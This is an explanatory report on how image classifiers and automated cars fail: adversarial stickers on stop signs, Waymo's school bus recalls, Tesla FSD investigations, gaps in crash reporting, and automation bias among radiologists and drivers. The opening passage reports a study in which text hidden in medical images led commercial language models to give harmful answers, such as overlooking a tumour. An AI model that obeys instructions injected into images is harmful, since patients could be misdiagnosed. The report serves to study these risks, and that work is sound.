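The study closest to a test of medical AI in use examined general-purpose models. Clusmann and colleagues reported in the same journal in 2025 that text hidden in medical images could make four models then on the market, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, give harmful answers, for example ones that overlooked a tumour. Doctors and patients could use these models, but no regulator had cleared them for diagnosis, and newer versions have since replaced them. None of these medical studies tested a cleared diagnostic product the way Wang and colleagues tested cars.

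### Does this matter on the road?

Lu and colleagues gave an early reason to doubt that altered signs would fool a moving car. The car sees a sign from many distances, and an alteration may work at only one of them. They printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, a standard detector found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by one of the attacks. At 1.5 metres, which corresponds to several metres for a full-sized sign, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect. They concluded that a car would make the right decision most of the time.

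The evidence was weak, because at the longer distance the detector was already missing most of the unaltered signs. Lu and colleagues also left open whether someone could design an alteration that worked from most viewpoints. Eykholt and colleagues soon did this for a classifier by designing for many distances and angles. By December 2017, three of the four sceptics had done the same for detectors. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) reports physical signs that fooled a detector, although the alterations had to be large.

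The argument about many views has since turned out to be half right. Many views protect a car that remembers signs against an attempt to hide one, because the car needs to detect the sign only once. They also make it more vulnerable to a fake sign, since a single false detection is enough.

Gilmer and colleagues raised a different objection in 2018, in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. Someone who wants cars to run a stop sign can knock it down, cover it or steal it, which takes no knowledge of neural networks and works on every car and human driver. Signs also fall over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with a missing stop sign, for example by using a map and watching for crossing traffic. A car that can do that will also cope with a sign that someone has hidden.

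One reply is that people notice a missing sign and report it, whereas an altered one may stay up for months. McAfee says that many people who saw the taped sign didn't realise anyone had changed it. An altered sign can also mislead automated cars while human drivers pass safely. If millions of cars use the same camera system, the same alteration could work on all of them. Ma and colleagues add that, unlike tampering with a sign, displaying a picture on a billboard or the back of a van may not break traffic law.

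These replies show that an altered sign has some advantages for an attacker, but not that anyone would want them. A vandal has little reason to care whether the sign stays up for months, and someone who wants to create a false speed limit could put up a convincing copy of a real sign. Gilmer and colleagues have the stronger argument about stop signs. Their objection is weaker for insurance fraud, where the attacker needs the picture to look normal to a human auditor, though even there submitting a photograph of someone else's mole may be easier.

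As of early December 2026, there is also no publicly documented case of an injury caused by someone altering a sign or a scan to fool a classifier. McAfee said in 2020 that an attacker could conceivably cause harm this way but called the work "highly academic at this time". The deaths and injuries that investigators have traced to automated driving, such as the death in the Tempe crash, did not involve such an attack.

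The lack of known cases is more reassuring for some attacks than for others. Stickers and tape would probably still be on the sign when the police arrived after a crash. Infrared light would leave no trace, and a hospital might never find out that someone had altered a scan. Finlayson and colleagues suggested storing a digital fingerprint of each image when the machine takes it, so that anyone can check later whether the file has changed. This would expose later tampering, but it would not catch a clinic that photographs the wrong mole.

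## Cars that ran red lights, stop signs and school bus signals

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's robotaxis drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. The buses' red lights were flashing and their stop signs were extended, and nobody had tampered with the buses. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs these cars without a driver, so nobody on board could brake.

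A car that runs a signal may have failed to detect it, mislabeled it, or read it correctly and then made a bad decision. A person may also have told the car to go. A bystander can't tell these causes apart. The school bus cases are unusual because the public documents often show which one was responsible.

### Buses that the cars had already stopped for

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, learned of the problem from the news. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes the incident in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus and halted. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and left along the other side, past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. It thought earlier incidents were very likely,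 because Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July and were adding about two million a week.

In December, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 cars and explained why in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo's cars are designed to avoid blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. In August the company released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do, and most of the fleet had it by mid-September. With this method, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way. The car then drove on to clear the path while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

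If this is right, the cars detected the bus and reacted to it, but the prediction was wrong, and the software then prioritized keeping out of the way over staying stopped. The classifier would probably have scored the same on pictures of school buses before and after the August release. Bad predictions of movement also contributed heavily to the Tempe crash.

The fix made staying stopped the higher priority. Waymo installed it between 5 and 17 November 2025, along with other changes to how the cars behave around school buses. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November, and of no collisions. It also argued that a car passing a bus could still detect a child with its sensors. That lowers the risk, but a child who runs out from behind a bus may be only a few metres from the car when the sensors first have a clear view.

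The explanation comes from Waymo, and NHTSA did not rely on it alone. A week before Waymo filed the recall, the agency asked the company, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), how its cars detect and classify stopped buses and when a remote worker may let a car proceed. For each incident, it also requested video alongside the car's planned path and its predictions of where other road users would go. An investigator could use this material to check whether the software had recognised the bus's signals before the car drove on.

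### A remote worker's wrong answer

An incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a school bus picking up children in clear weather just before 8 a.m. on a road with two through lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

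The car then sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

In this case, a person supplied the wrong label. The car had stopped correctly and would have been safer without the agent's answer. It may have consulted the agent because its software was uncertain or because Waymo requires a check before the car acts. It is still not known why the agent answered "No", and the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause.

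The design also relied heavily on a single answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car estimates a 90% chance that the signals are active, or odds of 9 to 1, and that remote workers answer wrongly 2% of the time. After a "No", the odds fall to 9 × 0.02/0.98, or about 0.18 to 1, which is still a 16% chance that the signals are on. Waiting for a bus with its signals off causes a short delay. If passing a bus that is loading children is even a hundred times worse, the car should wait unless the chance is below about 1%. Getting a second opinion, or making the car wait until its own cameras agreed with the agent, would have used the remote staff better.

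Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning had human drivers. Three drove by in the lane beside the bus, one overtook the Waymo while it was waiting, and one followed the Waymo past the bus.

### Incidents after the fix

The January incident happened about two months after Waymo finished installing its fix. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 Waymo cars to examine whether the earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents the agency had identified came after the fix.

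The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even though most of them came after it. The faulty software was in wide use for only about nine weeks, and the period since then is much longer. Suppose NHTSA counted 20 incidents in those nine weeks and 30 in the next 25 weeks of school. Most incidents would then have come after the fix, but the rate would have fallen from 2.2 a week to 1.2. Waymo's fleet was also growing, which would make the improvement per mile larger.

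The new incidents may also have other causes. For example, a change to the car's priorities can't prevent a remote worker from giving a wrong answer. NHTSA will examine whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the new incidents. Even a large drop in the rate would be a poor result if the original fault still caused some of them, because Waymo had reported correcting it in every car.

The number of violations is hard to establish. Claims Journal reports 19 documented by the Austin school district and six by schools in Atlanta. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. But Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) had already put the Austin figure at 20 in early January, before the incident with the remote worker. NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin in its own summary and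 keeps the total confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Some figures count citations and others count violations, which may explain part of the difference.

Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. This is encouraging, though schools were closed for much of the summer, and a car gets a citation only if a camera or an officer catches it. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company also said its fixes were sufficient in December 2025, when it refused a request from Texas authorities to suspend service. The January incident happened the next month.

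Waymo has acknowledged that its cars may also have failed to recognise freeway construction zones. In July 2026, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) listed two possible reasons why the cars drove into these zones at speed: the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the zone, or both. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes 11 more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 9 November, none with a collision or injury. California banned Waymo from the state's freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. It then recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 cars twice, once over the closed lanes and once because cars did not stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

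### Red lights and Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, so the driver is responsible for obeying signals. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into about 2.88 million Teslas with FSD. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes in which 23 people were hurt and none died. The agency sorted the reports by what the car did, and some appear in more than one category.

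| What the car allegedly did | Owners' complaints | Crash reports from Tesla | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran or misread a red light | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entered, or tried to enter, lanes for oncoming traffic | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Went straight from a turning lane, or turned from a lane for going straight | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The red-light reports probably include several different failures. Some owners said that the car's screen showed the wrong colour for the light, which suggests a misclassification. But in at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped completely and then driven into the junction while the light was still red. A car that stops has usually detected some reason to stop. It may then have followed a green light meant for another lane, or responded to other traffic moving off, but the cause isn't clear from the published descriptions.

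Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which led NHTSA to suspect that the problem was repeatable. Random errors would be spread across many junctions, so a cluster at one suggests a local cause, such as the position of the lights or a map error. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the problem there, but the same weakness may remain at junctions with a similar layout.

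By 3 December 2025, the count had risen to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). Most of the increase came from owners' complaints, which news of the investigation may have prompted. Crash reports, which Tesla has to file regardless of news coverage, rose only from 11 to 14.

In the same letter, NHTSA asked Tesla for a timeline of every crash, starting 30 seconds before the first violation. Each timeline had to show how the software classified the signals, signs and lane markings, whether those classifications were correct, whether they conflicted with the map, what the car planned to do and what information it gave the driver. Tesla also had to assess whether an attentive driver could have intervened. With these answers, NHTSA could tell in many cases whether the software had classified something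 wrongly or planned badly.

Tesla describes recent versions of Full Self-Driving (FSD) as trained end to end, so the traffic light shown on the car's screen may come from a different part of the software than the decision to go. The car could therefore drive through a light it displays as red or stop at one it displays as green.

The rate of these violations per mile is unknown. The investigation covers 2.88 million cars equipped with FSD, but some owners may hardly use it, so NHTSA asked for the number of miles driven each month with the system switched on.

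### Glare, fog and dust

In a separate investigation, the evidence points much more clearly to a failure to see. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, so FSD relies on cameras alone, and glare or airborne dust can blind them. The software is supposed to detect this and warn the driver. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one fatal, in which it may not have done so.

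In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system either didn't detect that its view was impaired or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it, and a better classifier would not have prevented this.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it on 27 June 2024 and began work the next day on an update to the software that detects a blinded camera. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA's investigation covers about 2.4 million cars. In March 2026, the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis, which can lead to a recall.

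A complaint about Tesla's driverless cars is at a much earlier stage. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) concerns a petition, received in September 2026, alleging that Tesla's Robotaxis speed past schools. It covers about 1,000 cars, whereas millions have supervised FSD. The evidence so far is four reports, three of them videos from social media, and none involves a crash. The file, which NHTSA opened in October, is only for deciding whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, the cars may have missed the signs, or they may have read them but misjudged whether the lower limit was in force at that hour, as Tesla's supervised system did in the Australian road test.

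### The stop sign in Buena Vista

At about 7 p.m. on 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 drove through a stop sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left. The Civic's driver, 82-year-old Stephen Field, died. The Tesla's driver and three passengers went to hospital with moderate injuries. Local news described the collision as an ordinary crash in which a driver had failed to stop.

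Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched the crash to a report that Tesla had sent to NHTSA. The report listed the car's driver assistance as "Verified Engaged", which means Tesla had confirmed from the car's own data that the system was engaged.

It isn't clear that the car in this crash misread anything. Lambert's headline names both FSD, which is meant to stop for stop signs, and Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system, which keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Basic Autopilot isn't meant to stop for stop signs, so if the driver was using it, the car may have worked as designed, and only the driver could have stopped it.

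If it was FSD, the software may have missed the sign, mislabelled it or planned badly. The driver may also have been pressing the accelerator, which can override the system's braking. Even a report of "engaged" leaves some doubt about whether the system was still on at impact, because the reporting rule covers any system in use within 30 seconds of the impact. At 45 mph, a car travels about 600 metres in that time. Tesla has told NHTSA that it holds the car's data, so the company can probably answer most of these questions, but the public can't.

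In 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at the end of a road in Key Largo, Florida, and killed a young woman, Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside a parked car. The driver had been reaching for a dropped phone with his foot on the accelerator. In a lawsuit over the crash, a jury found him mostly responsible and Tesla one third responsible in August 2025. The trial was largely about whether Tesla had let drivers trust Autopilot too much, and much less about how the software had classified the sign.

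### Braking for nothing

All of these cases are false negatives or wrong decisions to go. The opposite error, stopping for something that isn't there, draws far more complaints but less press coverage. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from 2021 and 2022 after receiving 354 complaints in nine months. Owners said their cars braked suddenly on the motorway for no apparent reason while driver assistance was on. NHTSA closed the investigation, which covered an estimated 416,000 cars, in July 2026.

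The complaints can't show how common the problem was, because very different rates of false braking seem possible. If each of those cars covered 9,000 miles in the nine months and braked for nothing once every 5,000 miles, there would have been about 750,000 false alarms, and the 354 complaints would represent one in every 2,100. If the cars did it only once every million miles, there would have been about 3,700 false alarms, and one in ten would have led to a complaint.

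Complaints about braking are not always caused by classifier errors either. The software may have mistaken a shadow for an obstacle, but it may also have correctly detected a lorry in the next lane and wrongly predicted that it would move into the car's lane, or followed a wrong speed limit.

A manufacturer can reduce false braking by making the car wait before it reacts, as Uber did before the Tempe crash, but the car then brakes later for real obstacles too. A regulator who presses a company hard to reduce false braking, without tracking how often its cars fail to brake, could make those cars more dangerous.

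### What the crash reports leave out

Much of the public information about these systems comes from crash reports required by a standing order that NHTSA issued in 2021. Manufacturers must report a serious crash, such as one that sends someone to hospital or inflates an airbag, if a Level 2 system was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies that run driverless cars must also report many minor crashes, so the two sets of reports can't be compared directly. For example, a crash that only dents a bumper may have to be reported if the car is a Waymo but not if it is a Tesla on FSD.

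The order lets a company ask NHTSA to keep three parts of a report confidential: the version of the automated system, whether the car was somewhere the system is designed to work, and the description of what happened. Tesla withheld three fields in the Buena Vista report, according to Lambert. NHTSA sees the full text, but readers of the public file learn that a car crashed with driver assistance on and very little about why.

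Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period it examined. A manufacturer also has to learn of a crash before it can report it, which is easy when the car sends it data but harder when the impact destroys the connection or the car is an older model.

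The largest gap is that the order doesn't cover violations without a crash. None of the known school bus violations involved a collision, so the order didn't require Waymo to report them. They became public because the buses in Austin have cameras on their stop arms, the school district counted the violations, and someone filmed the car in Atlanta. Few stop signs have a camera, so a robotaxi that runs a stop sign at an empty junction at night will probably not appear in any public count, although the company may have a complete recording.

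Drivers of supervised cars fill part of this gap by reporting incidents themselves. Of the first 58 reports about FSD, 44 were owners' complaints, and only three of those involved a crash. But many drivers who brake in time at a red light never report it to NHTSA, and a passenger in the back of a robotaxi may not notice that the car ran a stop sign.

The companies could supply better figures. NHTSA asked Waymo how many times each of its cars had encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing the number of illegal passes by the number of encounters would give a rate. Cameras on buses could be used to calculate the same rate for human drivers.

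### Compared with human drivers

Waymo's crash record looks much better than its record with school buses. According to Rivers, the company said in September 2026 that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Bloomberg Law's *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents* (2025) quotes an earlier claim of twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians, or about 92% fewer.

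Both figures come from Waymo, as does the most detailed published analysis, a 2025 paper in *Traffic Injury Prevention* by Kusano and colleagues, who work for the company. It compares 56.7 million miles without a human driver to human driving in the same cities. The cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions. The junction result is the most relevant here because a fleet that often ran red lights and stop signs would be expected to crash there. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, found a similarly large reduction in injury claims over 25.3 million miles.

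These studies have the usual weaknesses of company research, and the figures for human drivers need a correction for crashes that nobody reports to the police. But an error in that correction is unlikely to account for a gap of 90% or more, so Waymo's cars probably injure people much less often than human drivers do on the same roads. The 2025 paper doesn't cover the school bus fault because its data ends in January of that year, months before the faulty software came out.

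Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison. The fleet had driven 100 million miles by July 2025 and was adding two million a week. At that rate it would have reached about 240 million by November 2026, and probably more because the fleet was growing. Human drivers would have had two or three deaths over that distance, at the US average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used.

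A good crash record also doesn't excuse the violations. A car can pass a hundred school buses illegally without hitting anyone, because most of the time no child is in its path. Drivers have to stop every time because they can't tell when a child will be. Human drivers make separate mistakes, whereas one software release gave every car in Waymo's fleet the same fault within weeks. A successful fix reaches the whole fleet just as quickly, which no campaign aimed at human drivers could match.

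The IIHS counts 1,086 people killed and more than 135,000 injured in US crashes that involved running a red light in 2023. Americans drove about 3.3 trillion miles that year, so one person died this way for about every 3 billion miles. By the rule of three, FSD would need about 9 billion miles without such a death to show that it does no worse than human drivers. Even then, the result would describe the software and its supervising driver together. The investigation's 14 crashes can't be compared with the human total, because they include other violations and cover only the crashes that NHTSA heard about.

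Human drivers also often pass school buses illegally. In a one-day survey in 2019 by the association of state directors of pupil transportation, about 131,000 bus drivers in 39 states counted 95,319 illegal passes. At that rate, there would be 17 million in a 180-day school year, or about 5 for every million miles that Americans drive. The true figure is higher because many bus drivers didn't take part.

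Waymo received its 12 citations over about seven weeks, in which its cars drove roughly 14 million miles. That is a little under one citation per million miles, about a sixth of the human rate. But the human rate includes every illegal pass the bus drivers saw, while Waymo's includes only those that led to a citation and that Waymo linked to this fault. If only one in six illegal passes by Waymo's cars was counted, they illegally passed school buses about as often as human drivers do.

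## Whether doctors and drivers catch the error

Nobody on board a Waymo robotaxi can brake, but most neural classifiers on the market work alongside a person. Their makers can argue that some wrong labels are tolerable because a radiologist will spot the missed tumour or a driver will stop for the red light. This argument holds only if the person is looking, can see that the label is wrong, and has enough time and authority to overrule the machine. The operator in Tempe was watching her phone, and the remote worker in Austin wrongly answered a direct question about the school bus.

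### How much a checker helps

If software misses 10% of tumours and a doctor who reads the same scans catches half of those, 5% of all tumours go undetected. In general, if the software misses a share m of the tumours and the doctor catches a share c of those misses, a share m × (1 − c) of all tumours goes undetected.

The hard part is knowing c. A doctor who finds 80% of tumours will probably find a smaller share of those the software missed, because those tend to be faint. Seeing the software's result may lower that share further, since a doctor who notices a doubtful spot may let it go if the software hasn't marked it. The first four rows below use invented numbers.

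| How the person does on tumours the software missed | Caught | Still missed, out of all tumours |
|---|---|---|
| As well as on any other tumour | 80% | 2% |
| Worse, because these tumours are faint | 50% | 5% |
| Worse, and drops half of those findings because the software is silent | 25% | 7.5% |
| Never contradicts the software | 0% | 10% |
| NHS readers without the software | 71% | 2.9% |
| NHS readers with the software's marks on screen | 39% | 6.1% |

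The last two rows apply measurements from *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) to the same 10% miss rate. Ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases unaided, then read the same cases six weeks later with a commercial program. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the program missed. The median reader found about 10 of them unaided and between five and six with the program.

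The study was small, and all the readers worked unaided first. On healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged, the readers' specificity rose from 21% to 39%. The readers missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms in the second round, which could simply mean that they had become more reluctant to recall anyone. But the result fits the French study of lung clots, in which radiologists reading scans without the program caught all 14 clots that it had missed.

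Software can still help overall even if doctors catch fewer of its errors. Of 1,000 cancers, a program with a 10% miss rate overlooks 100, and seeing its output would make the NHS readers miss 32 of those that they would otherwise have found. To make up for this, the program would have to help them find 32 more of the other 900, an improvement of under four percentage points, which seems achievable. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms had a higher average AUC with software than without it, and in the Swedish trial, sensitivity was higher in the software group.

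### Radiologists given wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when one's own judgement would have been right. In the best-known measurement of it in radiology, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale that guides what happens to the patient next. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong.

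| Radiologists | Number | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so it overstates how much the system hurt the radiologists' performance. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* also cautions against applying the figures directly to clinical practice, because the system was simulated.

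The unrealistic error rate could bias the result in either direction. Suggestions that are wrong 30% of the time may confuse people, but they also give people reason to be suspicious. In ordinary screening, where about 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, a radiologist who reads 5,000 exams a year with software that misses 10% of cancers will encounter about three of its misses a year. After seeing the software be right thousands of times, that radiologist may trust it more than the radiologists in the experiment did.

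Experience seems to protect better against false alarms than against misses. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for weak, bulging arteries in the brain. When the software marked a harmless spot, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable only 23% of the time, down from 63% without the software. Very experienced readers did so 63% of the time with or without it. An expert can examine a false mark and reject it, but nothing prompts a reader to doubt the software when it misses a tumour.

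Eye tracking showed that the NHS readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times a second when they read the missed cancers with software, compared with 0.47 without it. Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, takes this to mean that their visual search contracted. But the drop is only about 6%, while the share of these cancers that they found fell by about 45%. Some readers may have looked straight at the tumour and decided that it was harmless because the software hadn't marked it, in which case telling them to look harder wouldn't help much.

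Software can also reinforce a mistake the doctor has already made. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's figure matched a pathologist's wrong estimate, the pathologist was less likely to correct it. Time pressure weakened this effect. Earlier research is mixed on whether hurried people rely more on machines, according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026).

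### Reading first, hiding doubtful results and explaining

The simplest safeguard is for doctors to decide before they see the software's answer. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier experiments, reports that this reduces over-reliance, and Pesapane recommends it to trainees. But it doesn't eliminate the problem. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (2026), trainee radiologists rated mammograms, saw the software's result and could then revise their answers. Some changed a rating because the software had pointed out something they had overlooked, which is how the check should work. But when only their confidence changed, it was mainly because they trusted the software more than themselves.

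Another option is to show how confident the software is, or to hide its doubtful predictions. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested hiding predictions with 259 American clinicians. Each clinician decided how to treat written cases based on real patients with severe breathing problems, which can come from pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or a combination. A model gave a score for each condition. For some clinicians, the researchers replaced its wrong scores with the message "the model defers to you". The figures cover the conditions on which the model was wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the researchers also hid to imitate an imperfect filter.

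| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments not given | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Wrong predictions hidden | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions eliminated the extra false positives but none of the extra false negatives. Many clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, although all of them had ticked a box to confirm that it wasn't one. The rate of missed treatments rose by 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used similar tools before and by 13 among the others, though the first group were also older and more often fully qualified physicians. A hospital would probably benefit less, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to hide, and real software can only estimate which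 ones are wrong.

The evidence that explanations help doctors catch a model's errors is weaker than it first looks. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 difficult cases in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Those who received step-by-step reasoning from GPT-4, a language model that can also read images, were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those with no help. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helps doctors spot the model's errors.

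Their figures on wrong advice don't clearly support this. When GPT-4's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong answer about 30% of the time if it showed step-by-step reasoning, and 25% to 31% if it gave little or no explanation. GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), which could account for some of the benefit. The worst format was a ranked list of five possible diagnoses. When the first entry was wrong, radiologists chose it 63% to 80% of the time, perhaps because a list looks as if someone has already weighed the alternatives.

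*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review, similarly concludes that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice. It adds that people defer more when an answer is harder to check. An explanation is therefore most likely to help if it makes checking easier, for example by pointing to a feature the doctor can measure on the scan.

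### Drivers who look away

A radiologist at least has to open each scan, but a driver supervising a Level 2 system may have nothing to do for an hour, and their attention drifts.

*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 people who drove Volvos with a system called Pilot Assist for four weeks. In two of the three groups, the odds that a driver was distracted or had both hands off the wheel while using the system were higher in the last two weeks than in the first two. Drivers in the third group were inattentive from the start and were distracted more than 30% of the time that the system was on, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Drivers may choose to use the system on easy roads, where they would have been less attentive anyway, but that doesn't explain why the first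 two groups became less attentive as they got used to it.

IIHS (2024) and its sister organisation, which studies insurance losses, found little evidence in crash records that a driver using a Level 2 system is safer than a driver alone. Their clearest results come from older BMW and Nissan models, so newer systems may do better.

In two fatal crashes in early 2024, neither the driver nor the car braked or steered away. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes, in which Ford Mustang Mach-E cars hit stationary vehicles on highways, killing three people in all. The cars were using BlueCruise, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. Jalopnik's *NTSB Recommends Ford BlueCruise Changes After Fatal Crash Investigation* reports that the driver in San Antonio was looking at the car's central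 display just before the impact at 74 mph. The driver in Philadelphia was drunk and looking at a phone.

In Philadelphia, a driver ahead of the Ford had just swerved around the same stopped cars, then lost control and hit a barrier. A driver who was looking could therefore see the obstacle, if only at the last moment. The NTSB found that overreliance on automation contributed to both crashes.

### Too late to brake

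Even an attentive driver needs time to take back control from an automated car. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average, and longer if they were holding a phone or another device. In many of these experiments, a sound or a light alerted the driver to take over. A car that has misread a red light usually gives no such signal, because its software hasn't detected a problem.

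In the earlier stop sign example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needed 50 metres to stop with firm braking and about 22 metres with the hardest braking. A driver who waits to see whether the car will brake has no reason to worry until it is 50 metres from the sign, and by 22 metres it is too late. The car covers the distance in between in 1.4 seconds, about half the average time people took in the experiments. To be safe, the driver would have to brake before the car had done anything wrong, and on nearly every approach the car would have been about to stop by itself.

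Drivers using Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) are responsible for obeying traffic signals. But in its investigation of FSD's red-light violations, the US regulator NHTSA (2025) is examining whether some of the system's actions "forestall the driver's supervision" when they come unexpectedly. The agency will look at what warning drivers got and how long they had to respond. In some of the reported incidents, the car moved into an oncoming lane with little notice.

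The error is particularly hard to catch when a car stops at a red light and then sets off again, because the driver assumes from the stop that the system has detected the light. At a gentle acceleration of 2 m/s², the car travels about 7 metres in 2.7 seconds, which could put it in the path of crossing traffic. A driver with a foot over the brake would react faster, but few drivers waiting at a red light expect the car to set off.

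Drivers' willingness to step in also depends on how the car responds when they steer. Some Level 2 systems switch off when the driver turns the wheel, while others let the driver steer a little and then carry on. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) reports that people used to the first kind are less willing to steer or put their hands on the wheel in tricky situations. Allowing some manual steering is one of the easier improvements to make, since it doesn't require a better classifier.

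### Warnings that people learn to ignore

People can also trust a machine too little. In the worked screening example, only 48 of the software's 446 flags were right, so a doctor who dismissed every flag without looking would be correct 89% of the time but miss every cancer the software had found.

The best evidence on ignored warnings comes from software that alerts doctors to risky prescriptions, though this software doesn't classify images. Van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed earlier studies and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. In 2014, Nanji and colleagues judged about half of a sample of overrides to be appropriate. But Ancker and colleagues reported in 2017 that primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one they received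 during a visit. This suggests that clinicians respond to the number of alerts as well as to the usefulness of each one.

Dismissed warnings belong in the checker calculation as well. If the doctor wrongly dismisses a share d of the software's correct flags, the total share of missed tumours is

m × (1 − c) + (1 − m) × d.

If the software misses 10% of tumours and the doctor catches half of those, 5% are still missed. If the doctor also dismisses 6% of the correct flags, another 5.4% are missed, and the total of 10.4% is worse than the software's own miss rate. The two rates are equal when the doctor dismisses about one correct flag in 18. If the doctor dismisses more than that, acting on every flag without a doctor would miss fewer tumours, though it would also send hundreds of healthy women for tests.

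American clinics widely adopted an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious spots on mammograms, but Pesapane notes that studies of hundreds of thousands of women later did not find the expected benefit. He attributes this partly to how radiologists read mammograms when they used the software.

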